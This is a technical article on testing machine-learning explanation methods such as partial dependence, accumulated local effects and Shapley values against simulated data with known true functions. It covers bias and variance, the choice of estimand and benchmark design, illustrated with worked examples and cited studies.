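# Testing explanation methods on simulated data with known answers: replicates, bias and variance, and sample size

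## What explanation methods estimate and why simulation can check them

Explanation methods summarise how a machine-learning model's predictions depend on its inputs. Many researchers also use them to learn about the world. They train a model on data, apply an explanation method, and read the resulting curve or ranking as a description of how the outcome depends on each input. That reading is hard to check on real data because the true relationship is unknown. In a simulation, the experimenter specifies the rule that produces the outcomes, trains a model on data generated from that rule, and compares the explanation with the rule.

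*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. An analyst wants to use the records of 918 patients to learn how heart disease relates to age and various medical measurements. She compares three models by their Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Logistic regression scores 0.130, a single decision tree 0.258, and a random forest (an average of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data) 0.125. She chooses the forest, fits it on 60% of the records and plots the predicted probability of disease against age. The curve rises with age and has a small bump near 55.

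She cannot tell where the bump comes from. Risk in the population might really have that shape. Or this forest might have fit a quirk of its 550 or so training records, and a forest grown on other patients would show no bump. The bump could also come from the plotting, since each point on the curve is an average over a finite number of rows and shifts a little when she recomputes it.

The data-generating process is the rule that produces the inputs and outcomes, including noise. The true function, $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, gives the expected outcome for given inputs. In the heart disease example, this is the share of people with the disease among all those with exactly the same measurements. A learner is a training procedure with fixed settings that turns a dataset into a fitted model, $\hat f$. The same learner produces a different $\hat f$ from a different sample of patients, and often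 from a different random seed. A replicate is one full repetition of the experiment, which consists of drawing data, training a model, explaining it and scoring the explanation.

### What each method computes

The formulas below work for any prediction function $h$, so we can apply them to both the fitted model and the true function and compare the results. The first result describes the model, and the second is a property of the data-generating process. The feature of interest is $x_S$, and $x_C$ stands for all the others.

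The simplest object is a curve for one person. Keep all of a patient's measurements except age, vary the age, and plot the prediction:

$$\text{ICE}^{(i)}(x_S) = h(x_S, x_C^{(i)}).$$

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each one is a what-if curve for a single row of data. Partial dependence (PD), which is older, is their average:

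$$\text{PD}(x_S) = E[h(x_S, X_C)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_S, x_C^{(i)}).$$

It gives the average prediction if everybody had age $x_S$ and otherwise stayed as they are.

Partial dependence can be unreliable when features are correlated, because it averages predictions over combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give the example of maximum heart rate in a stress test, which falls with age. To compute the curve at age 70, the method sets everyone's age to 70 but keeps their heart rates, so the model has to make predictions for 70-year-olds with the heart rates of young people, without having had any such data to learn from. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, illustrates the same problem with 200 points scattered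 tightly around the line $x_2 = x_1$. The average at $x_1 = 0.3$ is taken over the whole range of $x_2$, but most of that range has no data near $x_1 = 0.3$.

Apley's remedy is accumulated local effects (ALE):

$$\text{ALE}(x_S) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_S} E\!\left[\frac{\partial h(z, X_C)}{\partial z} \,\Big|\, X_S = z\right] dz - \text{constant}.$$

The method divides the feature into intervals. For example, for each patient aged between 50 and 52, it subtracts the prediction at 50 from the prediction at 52, then averages these differences. It adds up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. The curve's height at a given age is the accumulated effect of small changes in age, each measured only on patients near the ages being compared.

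The analyst's own plot was a third kind of curve, the conditional version of partial dependence, which averages the predictions over values of the other features that are plausible at each age. It also avoids impossible patients, but it mixes the effect of age with the effects of other features that change with age, as a regression does when it omits a relevant variable.

Permutation importance yields a single number per feature. With a loss $L$, such as squared error, and $\tilde X_S$ for resampled values of the feature,

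$$\text{PFI} = E[L(Y, h(\tilde X_S, X_C))] - E[L(Y, h(X))].$$

Permutation feature importance measures how much a model's prediction error increases when a feature's values are shuffled across rows. For a random forest on a smaller heart-disease dataset of 270 patients, Wright and colleagues report the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before, instead of the difference. Shuffling the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy raised the classification error by about 87%. This ratio doesn't show whether more visible vessels mean higher or lower risk.

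Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the payout is one prediction and the players are the $p$ features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

In this formula, $S$ is a set of features and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and the rest vary as in the data. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to one prediction over all possible orders of revealing the features. SHAP is the family of software commonly used to approximate it. A plot of SHAP values against age looks like an effect curve but may not be one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that the prediction is the sum of all the SHAP values plus a constant, so the plot for age matches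 the change in prediction only if the other features' SHAP values stay constant as age varies.

Last comes the average conditional effect, which Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, chose because it maps directly onto regression coefficients:

$$\text{ACE}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial h(x^{(i)})}{\partial x_k}.$$

It is the average slope of the prediction with respect to one feature. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere and equals the feature's coefficient.

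A function from Goldstein and colleagues shows how far apart these quantities can lie. They simulated

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \varepsilon,$$

with all three features independent and uniform between −1 and 1 and with noise of variance 1. The slope in $X_2$ is +5 when $X_3$ is positive and −5 when it is negative. They fitted gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, to 1,000 observations. The partial dependence plot for $X_2$ came out practically flat, although the feature plainly matters. The model had in fact learned the two slopes, and the individual curves showed them. Computing each quantity on the true function itself gives these answers for $X_2$:

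| Method | Answer for $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| Individual curves | straight lines with slope +5 or −5 |
| Partial dependence | flat at zero |
| Accumulated local effects | flat at zero |
| Average conditional effect | 0 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 16.7, on top of an unavoidable error of 1 |
| Shapley value at $X_2 = 0.5$, $X_3 > 0$ | 1.25 |

All of these are correct. The last row also shows a problem with SHAP plots. When $X_3$ is positive, the Shapley value of $X_2$ grows by 2.5 per unit while the prediction grows by 5, because the other half is attributed to $X_3$. A test of an explanation therefore has to specify its estimand, the exact quantity that the explanation should recover, before it can measure error.

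### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose an estimate $T$ aims at a true value $\theta$, and that repeating the study would give a different $T$ each time. The bias is the average estimate minus the truth, $E[T] - \theta$. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits exactly:

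$$E[(T-\theta)^2] = (E[T]-\theta)^2 + \text{Var}(T).$$

Take a true slope of 2.0 and a learner whose fitted models, over five replicates, have slopes of 1.5, 1.7, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.3. Their mean is 1.6, so the bias is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. The variance around 1.6 is 0.04. The mean squared error is 0.20, which one can confirm by squaring the five errors directly. (Dividing by four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample, gives a variance of 0.05, and the parts then add up only approximately.)

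A second learner gives 2.0, 2.6, 1.4, 2.5 and 1.5. Its bias is zero and its variance is 0.244, so its mean squared error is slightly higher than that of the biased learner. Averaging many fits would bring the second learner's estimate close to 2.0 but leave the first learner's at 1.6. An analyst with one estimate from one dataset cannot see either the bias or the variance.

### Why accuracy on real data does not settle the matter

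The analyst's forest predicted best, with a lead of 0.005 over logistic regression, but even a large lead would not be enough reason to trust it. Accuracy measures how close the predictions come to the outcomes where there are data, and functions with quite different slopes can be equally close there.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise of variance 1. A perfect model has a mean squared prediction error of 1.00. A model that predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has an error of 1.05, even though it halves the effect of $x_1$ and includes an effect of $x_2$ that does not exist. That difference in error would be easy to miss in a test set of ordinary size. If the correlation disappears, for instance because somebody sets $x_1$ by experiment, the second model's error rises to 1.50.

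Real learners can attribute part of one feature's effect to a correlated feature that has none. Pichler and Hartig simulated data with the same correlation, in which only one of the two features had an effect, and measured average conditional effects over 500 repetitions with 1,000 observations each. Random forests attributed the most effect to the feature that had none. Elastic net (a penalised linear regression) and boosted trees attributed less to it, and a neural network without regularisation was nearly unbiased. They note that predictions can be unbiased even when the estimated effects are biased, as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

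The statistician Leo Breiman named the general phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his hypothetical example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about nature. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) simulates data from a known function, $y = \sin((3x_1 + x_2)/5)$ plus noise, with a third feature $x_3$ that has no effect but correlates at 0.9 with the other two. A linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network all reached an $R^2$ of 0.729 and a root mean squared error of 0.354 on test data. The noise alone has a standard deviation of a third, so none of the four could improve much.

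The models' partial dependence curves still differ. The tree's curves are flat for everything except $x_1$, so it misses $x_2$. The forest's curve for $x_3$ rises, while the neural network's changes direction. Biecek and colleagues engineered this example, controlling seeds and settings until the scores agreed to the third or fourth decimal, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier work on real cancer gene-expression data in which classifiers of different families reached similar accuracy but ranked substantially different genes at the top.

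*Position* (McCormick, 2026) adds a simulation in which models with nearly identical errors on ordinary data make clearly different predictions once one input moves outside the observed range while the others stay fixed. Partial dependence requires such predictions when features are correlated. McCormick's wider argument is about hidden causes behind the measured variables, where more data of the same kind may never be enough to tell rival mechanisms apart. That problem is harder than the analyst's, and a benchmark avoids it if the true function uses the measured inputs themselves.

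*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes another kind of check, which does work on real data. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much predictive content they carry. This can expose a bad summary, as it did for one support vector machine on a real dataset, where the reconstruction from partial dependence was far worse than simply predicting the model's mean prediction for every case. But a curve can pass this check and still be wrong about the world, because the model it summarizes may be wrong.

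Wright and colleagues encountered this difficulty in their heart-disease data. Their forest's partial dependence curve falls between ages 30 and 43, which makes little medical sense, then climbs steeply between 52 and 60. They suggest the dip arose because few patients were under 40 and the study probably recruited young people who were unusually ill. Having too few young patients would make the curve unreliable even for people like those in the study, while skewed recruitment could leave it accurate for them but wrong for everyone else. The available data cannot show how much each cause contributed to the dip.

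In a simulation, the experimenter can compute the estimand from $f$ and subtract it from the explanation to get the error. The experimenter can also retrain on as many new independent samples as needed to measure bias and variance separately. Researchers who estimate treatment effects test their methods the same way. In one simulation from *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) set the true effect to 6, drew 200 datasets at each of three sample sizes, and scored the estimates by bias and root mean squared error.

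The result holds only for the simulated process, so it cannot show whether risk really bulges at 55 among the analyst's patients. She could, however, simulate similar patients whose risk rises smoothly with age and count how often a forest produces a bulge of that size anyway. If it happened in a third of the replicates, her plot would be weak evidence of a real bulge.

### From the true function to the plotted curve

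Goldstein and colleagues called the partial dependence estimate a "twofold" approximation. It uses the fitted model in place of the true function and averages over the observed rows instead of the whole population, and both substitutions introduce error.

```
true function
     |
     |   training on one finite, noisy dataset
     |   -> model bias, model variance
     v
fitted model
     |
     |   averaging over a finite set of rows
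     |   -> estimation bias, estimation variance
     v
computed explanation
```

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the fitted models a learner might produce. A straight-line model has this bias wherever the true relationship is curved, and so does a forest that splits an effect among correlated features. Model variance comes from differences between training runs. Even when the model is fixed, computing its curve from different rows of data gives slightly different results, which is estimation variance. Estimation bias is a systematic gap between the computed curve and the fitted model's exact curve. It can arise, for example, when the intervals of an accumulated local effects plot are too coarse. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derive the exact formula for how these parts add up to the total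 error.

An experimenter can also test the explanation method separately from the trained model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs every synthetic experiment twice. In one run, the true function serves as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. In the other, the method explains a random forest, a boosted model or a neural network trained on noisy samples, and the extra error comes from the model, including interactions that are absent from the true function.

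The analyst suspects that the bump may belong to the true function, enter during training, or enter during the averaging, and each possibility corresponds to a place on this chain. Molnar and colleagues help her investigate by refitting the forest 15 times on resampled records and averaging the curves. The bump, which they now place around 50, becomes smoother, and the confidence band is wider than the one for a single model. They conclude that part of the bump comes from uncertainty in model fitting. However, all 15 forests came from the same learner and from overlapping sets of the same 918 patients. If random forests tend to distort a curve of this shape, the average of the 15 has the same distortion, and more refitting on those records would not reveal it.

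### The steps of a benchmark

Heiß and colleagues worked in an order that suits most tests of this kind, and their settings give an idea of the scale.

1. Write down the data-generating process: the distribution of the features with their correlations, the true function, and the noise. One of their three processes uses $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus two features that have no effect.
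2. Choose the estimand and compute it from the true function. Where an exact formula is awkward, apply the explanation method to $f$ on a large fresh sample; they used 10,000 rows.
3. Fix the learners and their settings before the replicates begin. They used XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves. Each came in a well-tuned version and in one that they made overfit on purpose.
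4. Draw a training sample and fit the model.
5. Compute the explanation on the chosen rows, at the same feature values every time. They used 100 grid points and centred each curve.
6. Subtract the estimand at each grid point and store the error.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new data. They ran 30 replicates for each combination of process, learner and sample size.
8. Calculate the bias, variance and mean squared error across replicates at each grid point, then average over the grid.
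9. To separate the two sources of variance, keep each fitted model fixed and recompute its explanation on new sets of rows, 30 of them in their case.
10. Change one condition, such as the number of training rows (they compared 1,250 with 10,000), and run the whole procedure again.

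## Choosing the true answer to score against

An experimenter who knows the true function still has to choose what to measure an explanation's error against. She can compare a forest's estimated partial dependence curve with the true function's curve, with that forest's exact curve, or with the average curve of all the forests the learner might have grown. The same estimate can score well against one of these and badly against another.

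### Three targets

Molnar and colleagues define all three for partial dependence. The true curve, $PD_f$, is the result of applying the method to the true function. The model's curve, $PD_{\hat f}$, is the result for one fitted model, averaged over unlimited rows. The learner's average curve, $E_F[PD_{\hat f}]$, is the mean of the models' curves over $F$, the distribution of fitted models that the learner produces from different training samples and seeds.

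| Target | A small error means | A large error means |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | the plot describes the process behind the data | the learner, the training sample or the computation went wrong, and the score alone does not tell which |
| Model's curve | the plot describes this model accurately, whether or not the model is right | too few rows, intervals that are too coarse, or a faulty program |
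| Learner's average curve | the plot is typical of what this learner produces | an unusual training sample or seed, or an imprecise computation |

An explanation method can describe a wrong model perfectly. Suppose $y = x^2$, where $x$ is standard normal, and we fit a straight line. The best line is flat because the high outcomes at the two ends cancel each other's effect on the slope. Its partial dependence curve is also flat, and a correct program will compute that curve without error. But as a description of the process that generated the data, the curve has a mean squared error of 2, the entire variance of $y$.

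Molnar and colleagues' simulations contain a less obvious case. They generated data from

$$y = x_1 - \sqrt{1-x_2} + x_3x_4 + (x_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon,$$

with features uniform between 0 and 1, and fitted linear models among others. From 15 fits at a time they computed 95% confidence intervals for partial dependence. When every fit had fresh data, the intervals for the linear models contained their target 95% of the time, with 100 observations and with 1,000. Yet no linear model can reproduce the square root. The target was the learner's average curve, which they estimated from 10,000 separate runs. The true curve for $x_2$ climbs steeply near 1, and the best straight line ends 0.27 too low there. With enough data an interval around the line will exclude the truth at that end, and it will still cover the learner's average as often as promised.

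The three targets lie on one chain, so the total error is a sum of three differences:

$$\widehat{PD}_{\hat f} - PD_f = \underbrace{(\widehat{PD}_{\hat f} - PD_{\hat f})}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{(PD_{\hat f} - E_F[PD_{\hat f}])}_{\text{this training run}} + \underbrace{(E_F[PD_{\hat f}] - PD_f)}_{\text{the learner}}.$$

### One function, three right answers

Choosing the true function as the target leaves a second decision open, because different methods have different true curves. The first process that Heiß and colleagues simulate is simple enough to work out by hand:

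$$f(x) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among rows with $X_1 = z$, the other feature then has mean $0.9z$ and variance $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The derivations need nothing else.

Partial dependence fixes $x_1$ and averages over all values of $X_2$, whatever $x_1$ is. Since $E[X_2] = 0$ and $E[X_2^2] = 1$,

$$PD(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + x_1 \cdot 0 = x_1 + 0.5.$$

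Centring removes the constant and leaves $x_1$.

Accumulated local effects start from the slope, $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 1 + x_2$. Near $X_1 = z$ the average slope is $1 + 0.9z$, and adding up the slopes gives

$$ALE(x_1) = \int (1 + 0.9z)\,dz = x_1 + 0.45x_1^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The conditional mean curve is the average outcome among rows that have this value of $x_1$:

$$E[f \mid X_1 = x_1] = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81x_1^2 + 0.19) + x_1 \cdot 0.9x_1 = x_1 + 1.305x_1^2 + 0.095.$$

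After centring, the three curves take these values:

| $x_1$ | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −0.65 | 1.915 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.305 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.35 | 5.915 |

At $x_1 = -2$ the curves slope in different directions. Rows there typically have $x_2$ near −1.8, so a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the outcome by about 0.8 per unit, and the accumulated local effects curve falls. Partial dependence averages the slope over all values of $x_2$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The conditional mean is high there because low values of $x_1$ come with low values of $x_2$, which makes $x_2^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ both large. With a general correlation $\rho$, the coefficient on $x_1^2$ is 0 for partial dependence, $\rho/2$ for accumulated local effects and $\rho + \rho^2/2$ for the conditional mean. The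 three curves coincide only when the features are uncorrelated.

Suppose a learner recovers $f$ exactly, and the experimenter computes its partial dependence without error but scores it against the accumulated-effects truth. The difference, $-0.45(x_1^2 - 1)$, is the same in every replicate, so the variance is zero and the mean squared error of $0.45^2 \times 2 = 0.405$ appears to be entirely bias. Scoring against the conditional mean instead gives a spurious mean squared error of 3.41. For comparison, the well-tuned additive models of Heiß and colleagues, with 1,250 observations, had a mean squared error of 0.0051 for this feature when scored against the partial dependence truth.

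Scoring against the wrong quantity can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model trained on unlimited rows without $x_2$ can at best learn the average outcome for each $x_1$. This is the conditional mean curve, and the model's partial dependence is the same curve. Scoring partial dependence against the conditional mean would therefore give this incomplete model an error of zero and the perfect model an error of 3.41.

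The true Shapley values also depend on which version is used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two. The interventional version lets the unrevealed features vary independently of the revealed ones, as partial dependence does. The conditional, or observational, version draws the unrevealed features from their distribution given the revealed ones. For the function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with standard normal features, the interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, because each carries information about the other.

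When two inputs are perfectly correlated, the true partial dependence depends on how the experimenter writes the formula. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the formulas $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + 1.5x_1^2$ generate identical data. Partial dependence for $x_1$ is a straight line under the first formula and a parabola under the second, and no learner could determine from the data which formula was used. Molnar and colleagues state formally that, in general, the expected outcome is undefined at combinations of inputs that never occur. At a correlation of 0.9, the true partial dependence is well defined, but it depends on regions where a training sample has few rows.

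### Computing the truth

The cleanest way to get a true curve is to derive it algebraically, and Heiß and colleagues had formulas for two of their three processes. When there is no formula, the experimenter runs the explanation program on $f$ with a large fresh sample, as in step 2 of the benchmark.

The fresh sample adds a small error. For the worked function, averaging over $n$ rows gives the centred curve $x_1(1 + \bar x_2)$, where $\bar x_2$ is the sample mean of $x_2$. This is a straight line whose slope typically differs from 1 by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rows and 0.06 for 250. An experimenter who computes the truth once, on a small sample, repeats the same error in every replicate and will report it as bias. If one program computes both curves, a bug can also distort them in the same way and cancel out when they are compared. Checking the program against a function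 with a known formula guards against this.

An accumulated local effects curve can also differ from the exact curve because the program has to divide the feature into intervals. The exact curve rises by 5.6 from $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = 3$. If this range is a single interval, the program multiplies its width, 2, by the average slope among the rows in it. Most of those rows lie near the lower end, with a mean $x_1$ of 1.51, so the computed rise is $2 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 1.51) = 4.72$. The shortfall of 0.88 remains even with a perfect model and unlimited rows. Using four intervals of half a unit each reduces it to 0.07.

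If the experimenter computes the truth with the same wide interval, the truth also rises by 4.72 and the error disappears from the results. Heiß and colleagues deliberately used the same intervals for the truth and the estimates, because they wanted to measure how much models and samples contribute to the error. Measuring how far a published plot may lie from the exact curve requires computing the truth with algebra or very narrow intervals.

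For explanations of single predictions, experimenters often compute the true answer from derivatives. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods on classification tasks with 20 features. In its linear task, 15 of the features are pure noise, and the truth has a closed form: a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, as a share of the total. In the non-linear tasks, the experimenters evaluate the true score function 0.0001 above and below each feature's value, turn the difference into a slope, and multiply it by the input. The truth is therefore an input-times-gradient score, the same kind of score that the paper's own method refines. On most curved functions, even an exact Shapley value would show an error against it, so the comparison is fair among gradient methods but much less fair to other methods.

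### Designing the simulated data

Friedman's function, a standard test case since 1991, combines several shapes in one formula:

$$f(x) = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

The features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and Heiß and colleagues add two more that have no effect. A learner has to recover two linear effects, a U-shaped effect and an interaction. The true partial dependence of $x_1$ is $10(1 - \cos \pi x_1)/(\pi x_1)$, which rises from 0 to about 7.2 at $x_1 = 0.74$ and then falls to 6.4 at $x_1 = 1$. The decline is a good test of whether a smooth learner flattens real detail. Because the features are independent, partial dependence and accumulated local effects have the same true curve up to a constant, so they can be compared directly, but the function cannot show how correlation affects either of them.

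Their third process is an equation from Feynman's physics lectures for the combined amplitude of two waves,

$$f = \sqrt{(x_1 + x_2\cos\delta)^2 + (x_2\sin\delta)^2},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amplitudes and $\delta = \theta_1 - \theta_2$ is the difference between the two phases. They included it because the usual test functions have little to do with real problems. The phases vary evenly around the full circle, and this has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Whatever value $\theta_1$ has, the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ also varies evenly around the circle, so the average outcome is the same for every $\theta_1$. The true partial dependence of a phase is therefore flat, exactly like that of the two added features with no effect. Phases matter a great deal for individual outcomes, and permutation importance would separate them from the useless features at once.

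More noise makes the learner's task harder. Heiß and colleagues set the standard deviation of the outcome to five times that of the noise, so a perfect model would explain 96% of the variance. In one of the processes that Molnar and colleagues simulate, $y = x_1 - x_2 + \varepsilon$ with uniform features and a noise variance of 1, the signal has a variance of only 1/6, so a perfect model would explain 14%. The first noise level occurs in engineering and the second in much of medicine and social science. A ranking of learners at one noise level may not hold at the other.

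Noise with mean zero leaves the true function unchanged in regression but not in classification. If the class depends on whether a score plus noise passes a threshold, more noise makes the probability of the class change more gradually with the score. The experimenter then has to choose the score or the probability as the true answer, and explain the same quantity in the fitted model.

The true effect of an irrelevant feature is zero, so any effect a method reports for it is false. Irrelevant features provide a stronger test when they correlate with features that matter, but then whether the true answer is still zero depends on the estimand. If $y = x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ only correlates with $x_1$ at 0.9, the true partial dependence of $x_2$ is flat, while its conditional mean curve is $0.9x_2$. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference on real data. They trained a linear model to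 predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional Shapley values for body mass index were zero, while the conditional ones were nonzero because it correlates with the inputs the model did use.

### Truth about the data or truth about the model

Many researchers who evaluate explanation methods object to taking the truth from the data-generating process at all. A model may predict well without using the features that the experimenter intended, and an explanation that faithfully reports what the model does would then get a bad score. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that when the explanation and the planted answer disagree, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. In one of the paper's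 examples, a synthetic dataset of Gaussian clusters, the generator defines the horizontal feature as irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster by this feature.

The same problem occurs with images and graphs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examined an earlier image dataset and found that one model could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone, the background alone, or both together, so the planted answer was not the only way to solve the task. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily rely on the important features of synthetic data. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in some graph benchmarks, a trivial baseline such as picking a random node or edge recovers the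 supposed true answer. Scoring random explanations before any real ones is an easy way to check for this last fault.

One response is to design the data so that a model cannot succeed by other means. The 2021 study does this, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class. Another response is to score explanations only on the cases the model gets right, as *AGOP-IxG* does with about 920 of 1,000 test rows in its linear task and 840 in its interaction task. This removes rows where the network clearly departs from the process, but the network can still predict the correct label from the wrong features.

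A more thorough response is to take the true answer from the model itself. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build networks by hand because an imperfect trained model may not match the answers in its data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead run experiments on a trained model. In their tabular task, each feature has 100 equal steps between 0 and 1. They lower one feature by one step and record how much the model's output changes. Their time-series model classified poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.63. They argue that the low score does no harm, because the recorded changes describe the model whether or not it is accurate.

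This answers the objection about blame, but it brings back the problem of mismatched estimands. Suppose the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with equal weights, and the row to explain is (0.1, 0.9). Lowering either feature by one step changes the output equally, so the recorded truth is an even split of importance. Shapley values computed against a baseline of zero, as in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' work, give a split of one to nine. Both describe the model correctly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) handle this more carefully in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They use models that are sums of known terms, so each term's contribution is the truth, and they convert each method's output to the same definition before comparing. For example, SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so they add the average back. When a term involves two features,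 they compare its contribution with the sum of the two features' attributions.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing an evaluation that needs no ideal explanation for comparison. An analyst choosing a method for real data has to work this way, but doing so in a simulation would discard the known answers it was built to provide.

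The argument for scoring against the true function comes from researchers who want to use models to learn about the world. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) separate two purposes that they think the field has mixed up. A model audit examines what a particular model does, including its mistakes, while scientific inference uses the model to learn about the phenomenon. In their example, a researcher studies school grades in Portugal. Her linear model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the grade in Portuguese exceeds the average, so she can read the association directly from the coefficient. A neural network with all the available features lowers the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students. She can still learn from the network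 as a whole if she uses it to estimate a quantity that is also a property of students and grades. Freiesleben and colleagues favour conditional curves for this purpose and stress that, without further assumptions, these show associations and not causes. For the worked function, their choice would be $x_1 + 1.305x_1^2$.

Chen and colleagues present an experiment for each side. For the audit, they trained a logistic regression on loan data and imagined applicants who lower their predicted risk of default by moving their features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants changed features in the order ranked by interventional Shapley values than in the order ranked by conditional ones. The experiment illustrates the argument well, but in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly the change in log odds from moving that feature to its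 mean, so the result follows from the formula.

The outcome of their second experiment was not settled in advance. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear regression that keeps few features and tends to pick one from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values give some credit to genes that the lasso dropped. Elastic net spreads weight over correlated genes during training, so even interventional values reflected the correlations, and conditional values were less necessary. A scientist can therefore correct for how a learner selects among correlated features either in the explanation or in the training.

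Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional version for almost every use, and Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version in risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model at points that never occur.

For partial dependence and accumulated local effects, a simulation can largely separate the explanation method's errors from the learner's. The experimenter has the true function and can query the fitted model as often as she likes, so she can compute both $PD_f$ and $PD_{\hat f}$ to any precision she needs. In the earlier example, the model predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ when only $x_1$ matters, so its partial dependence for $x_2$ has a slope of one half. This curve describes the model correctly, but the true slope is zero,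 so the whole error comes from the learner. The plot would still mislead someone using it to study the world, so she should care about the score against the true function. However, it would be unfair to publish that score as a judgment of partial dependence itself.

### Are the test functions too simple?

Akhavan Rahnama also objects that synthetic datasets are less complex than real ones, so we can learn little from them about how explanations behave on complex data. This objection applies to functions of four or seven features with textbook distributions, and Heiß and colleagues list the low dimension of their settings as a limitation.

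Carmichael and Scheirer reply that failure on easy cases is informative. They generated 2,000 random formulas with varying numbers of features, interactions and irrelevant variables. SHAP came closest to the truth, but every method's errors grew with the number of features and interactions. Ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than these formulas, so a method that explains the formulas poorly should not be expected to work on the networks. Lee and colleagues also defend simple tests, comparing theirs to unit tests in software, each of which isolates one behaviour so that a failure points to its cause.

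Both replies are more convincing for failures than for successes. A method that passes a test on data simulated from a sum of five terms may still fail on a hospital's records. A failure carries over only to data where its cause is present, so one caused by a correlation of 0.9 between features need not worry an analyst whose features are nearly independent.

Combining real features with a simulated outcome, as Chen and colleagues did with the genes, removes part of the objection. The correlations, skewed distributions and gaps in the data are real, and only the link from features to outcome is invented. Chen and colleagues still used a plain sum for that link, and real drug responses may depend on combinations of genes. The analyst with the heart-disease records could also keep her patients' measurements and simulate only the diagnoses. She could simulate new diagnoses as often as she liked,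 but she could not draw new patients, so her replicates would leave out the variation that comes from which patients enter the study.

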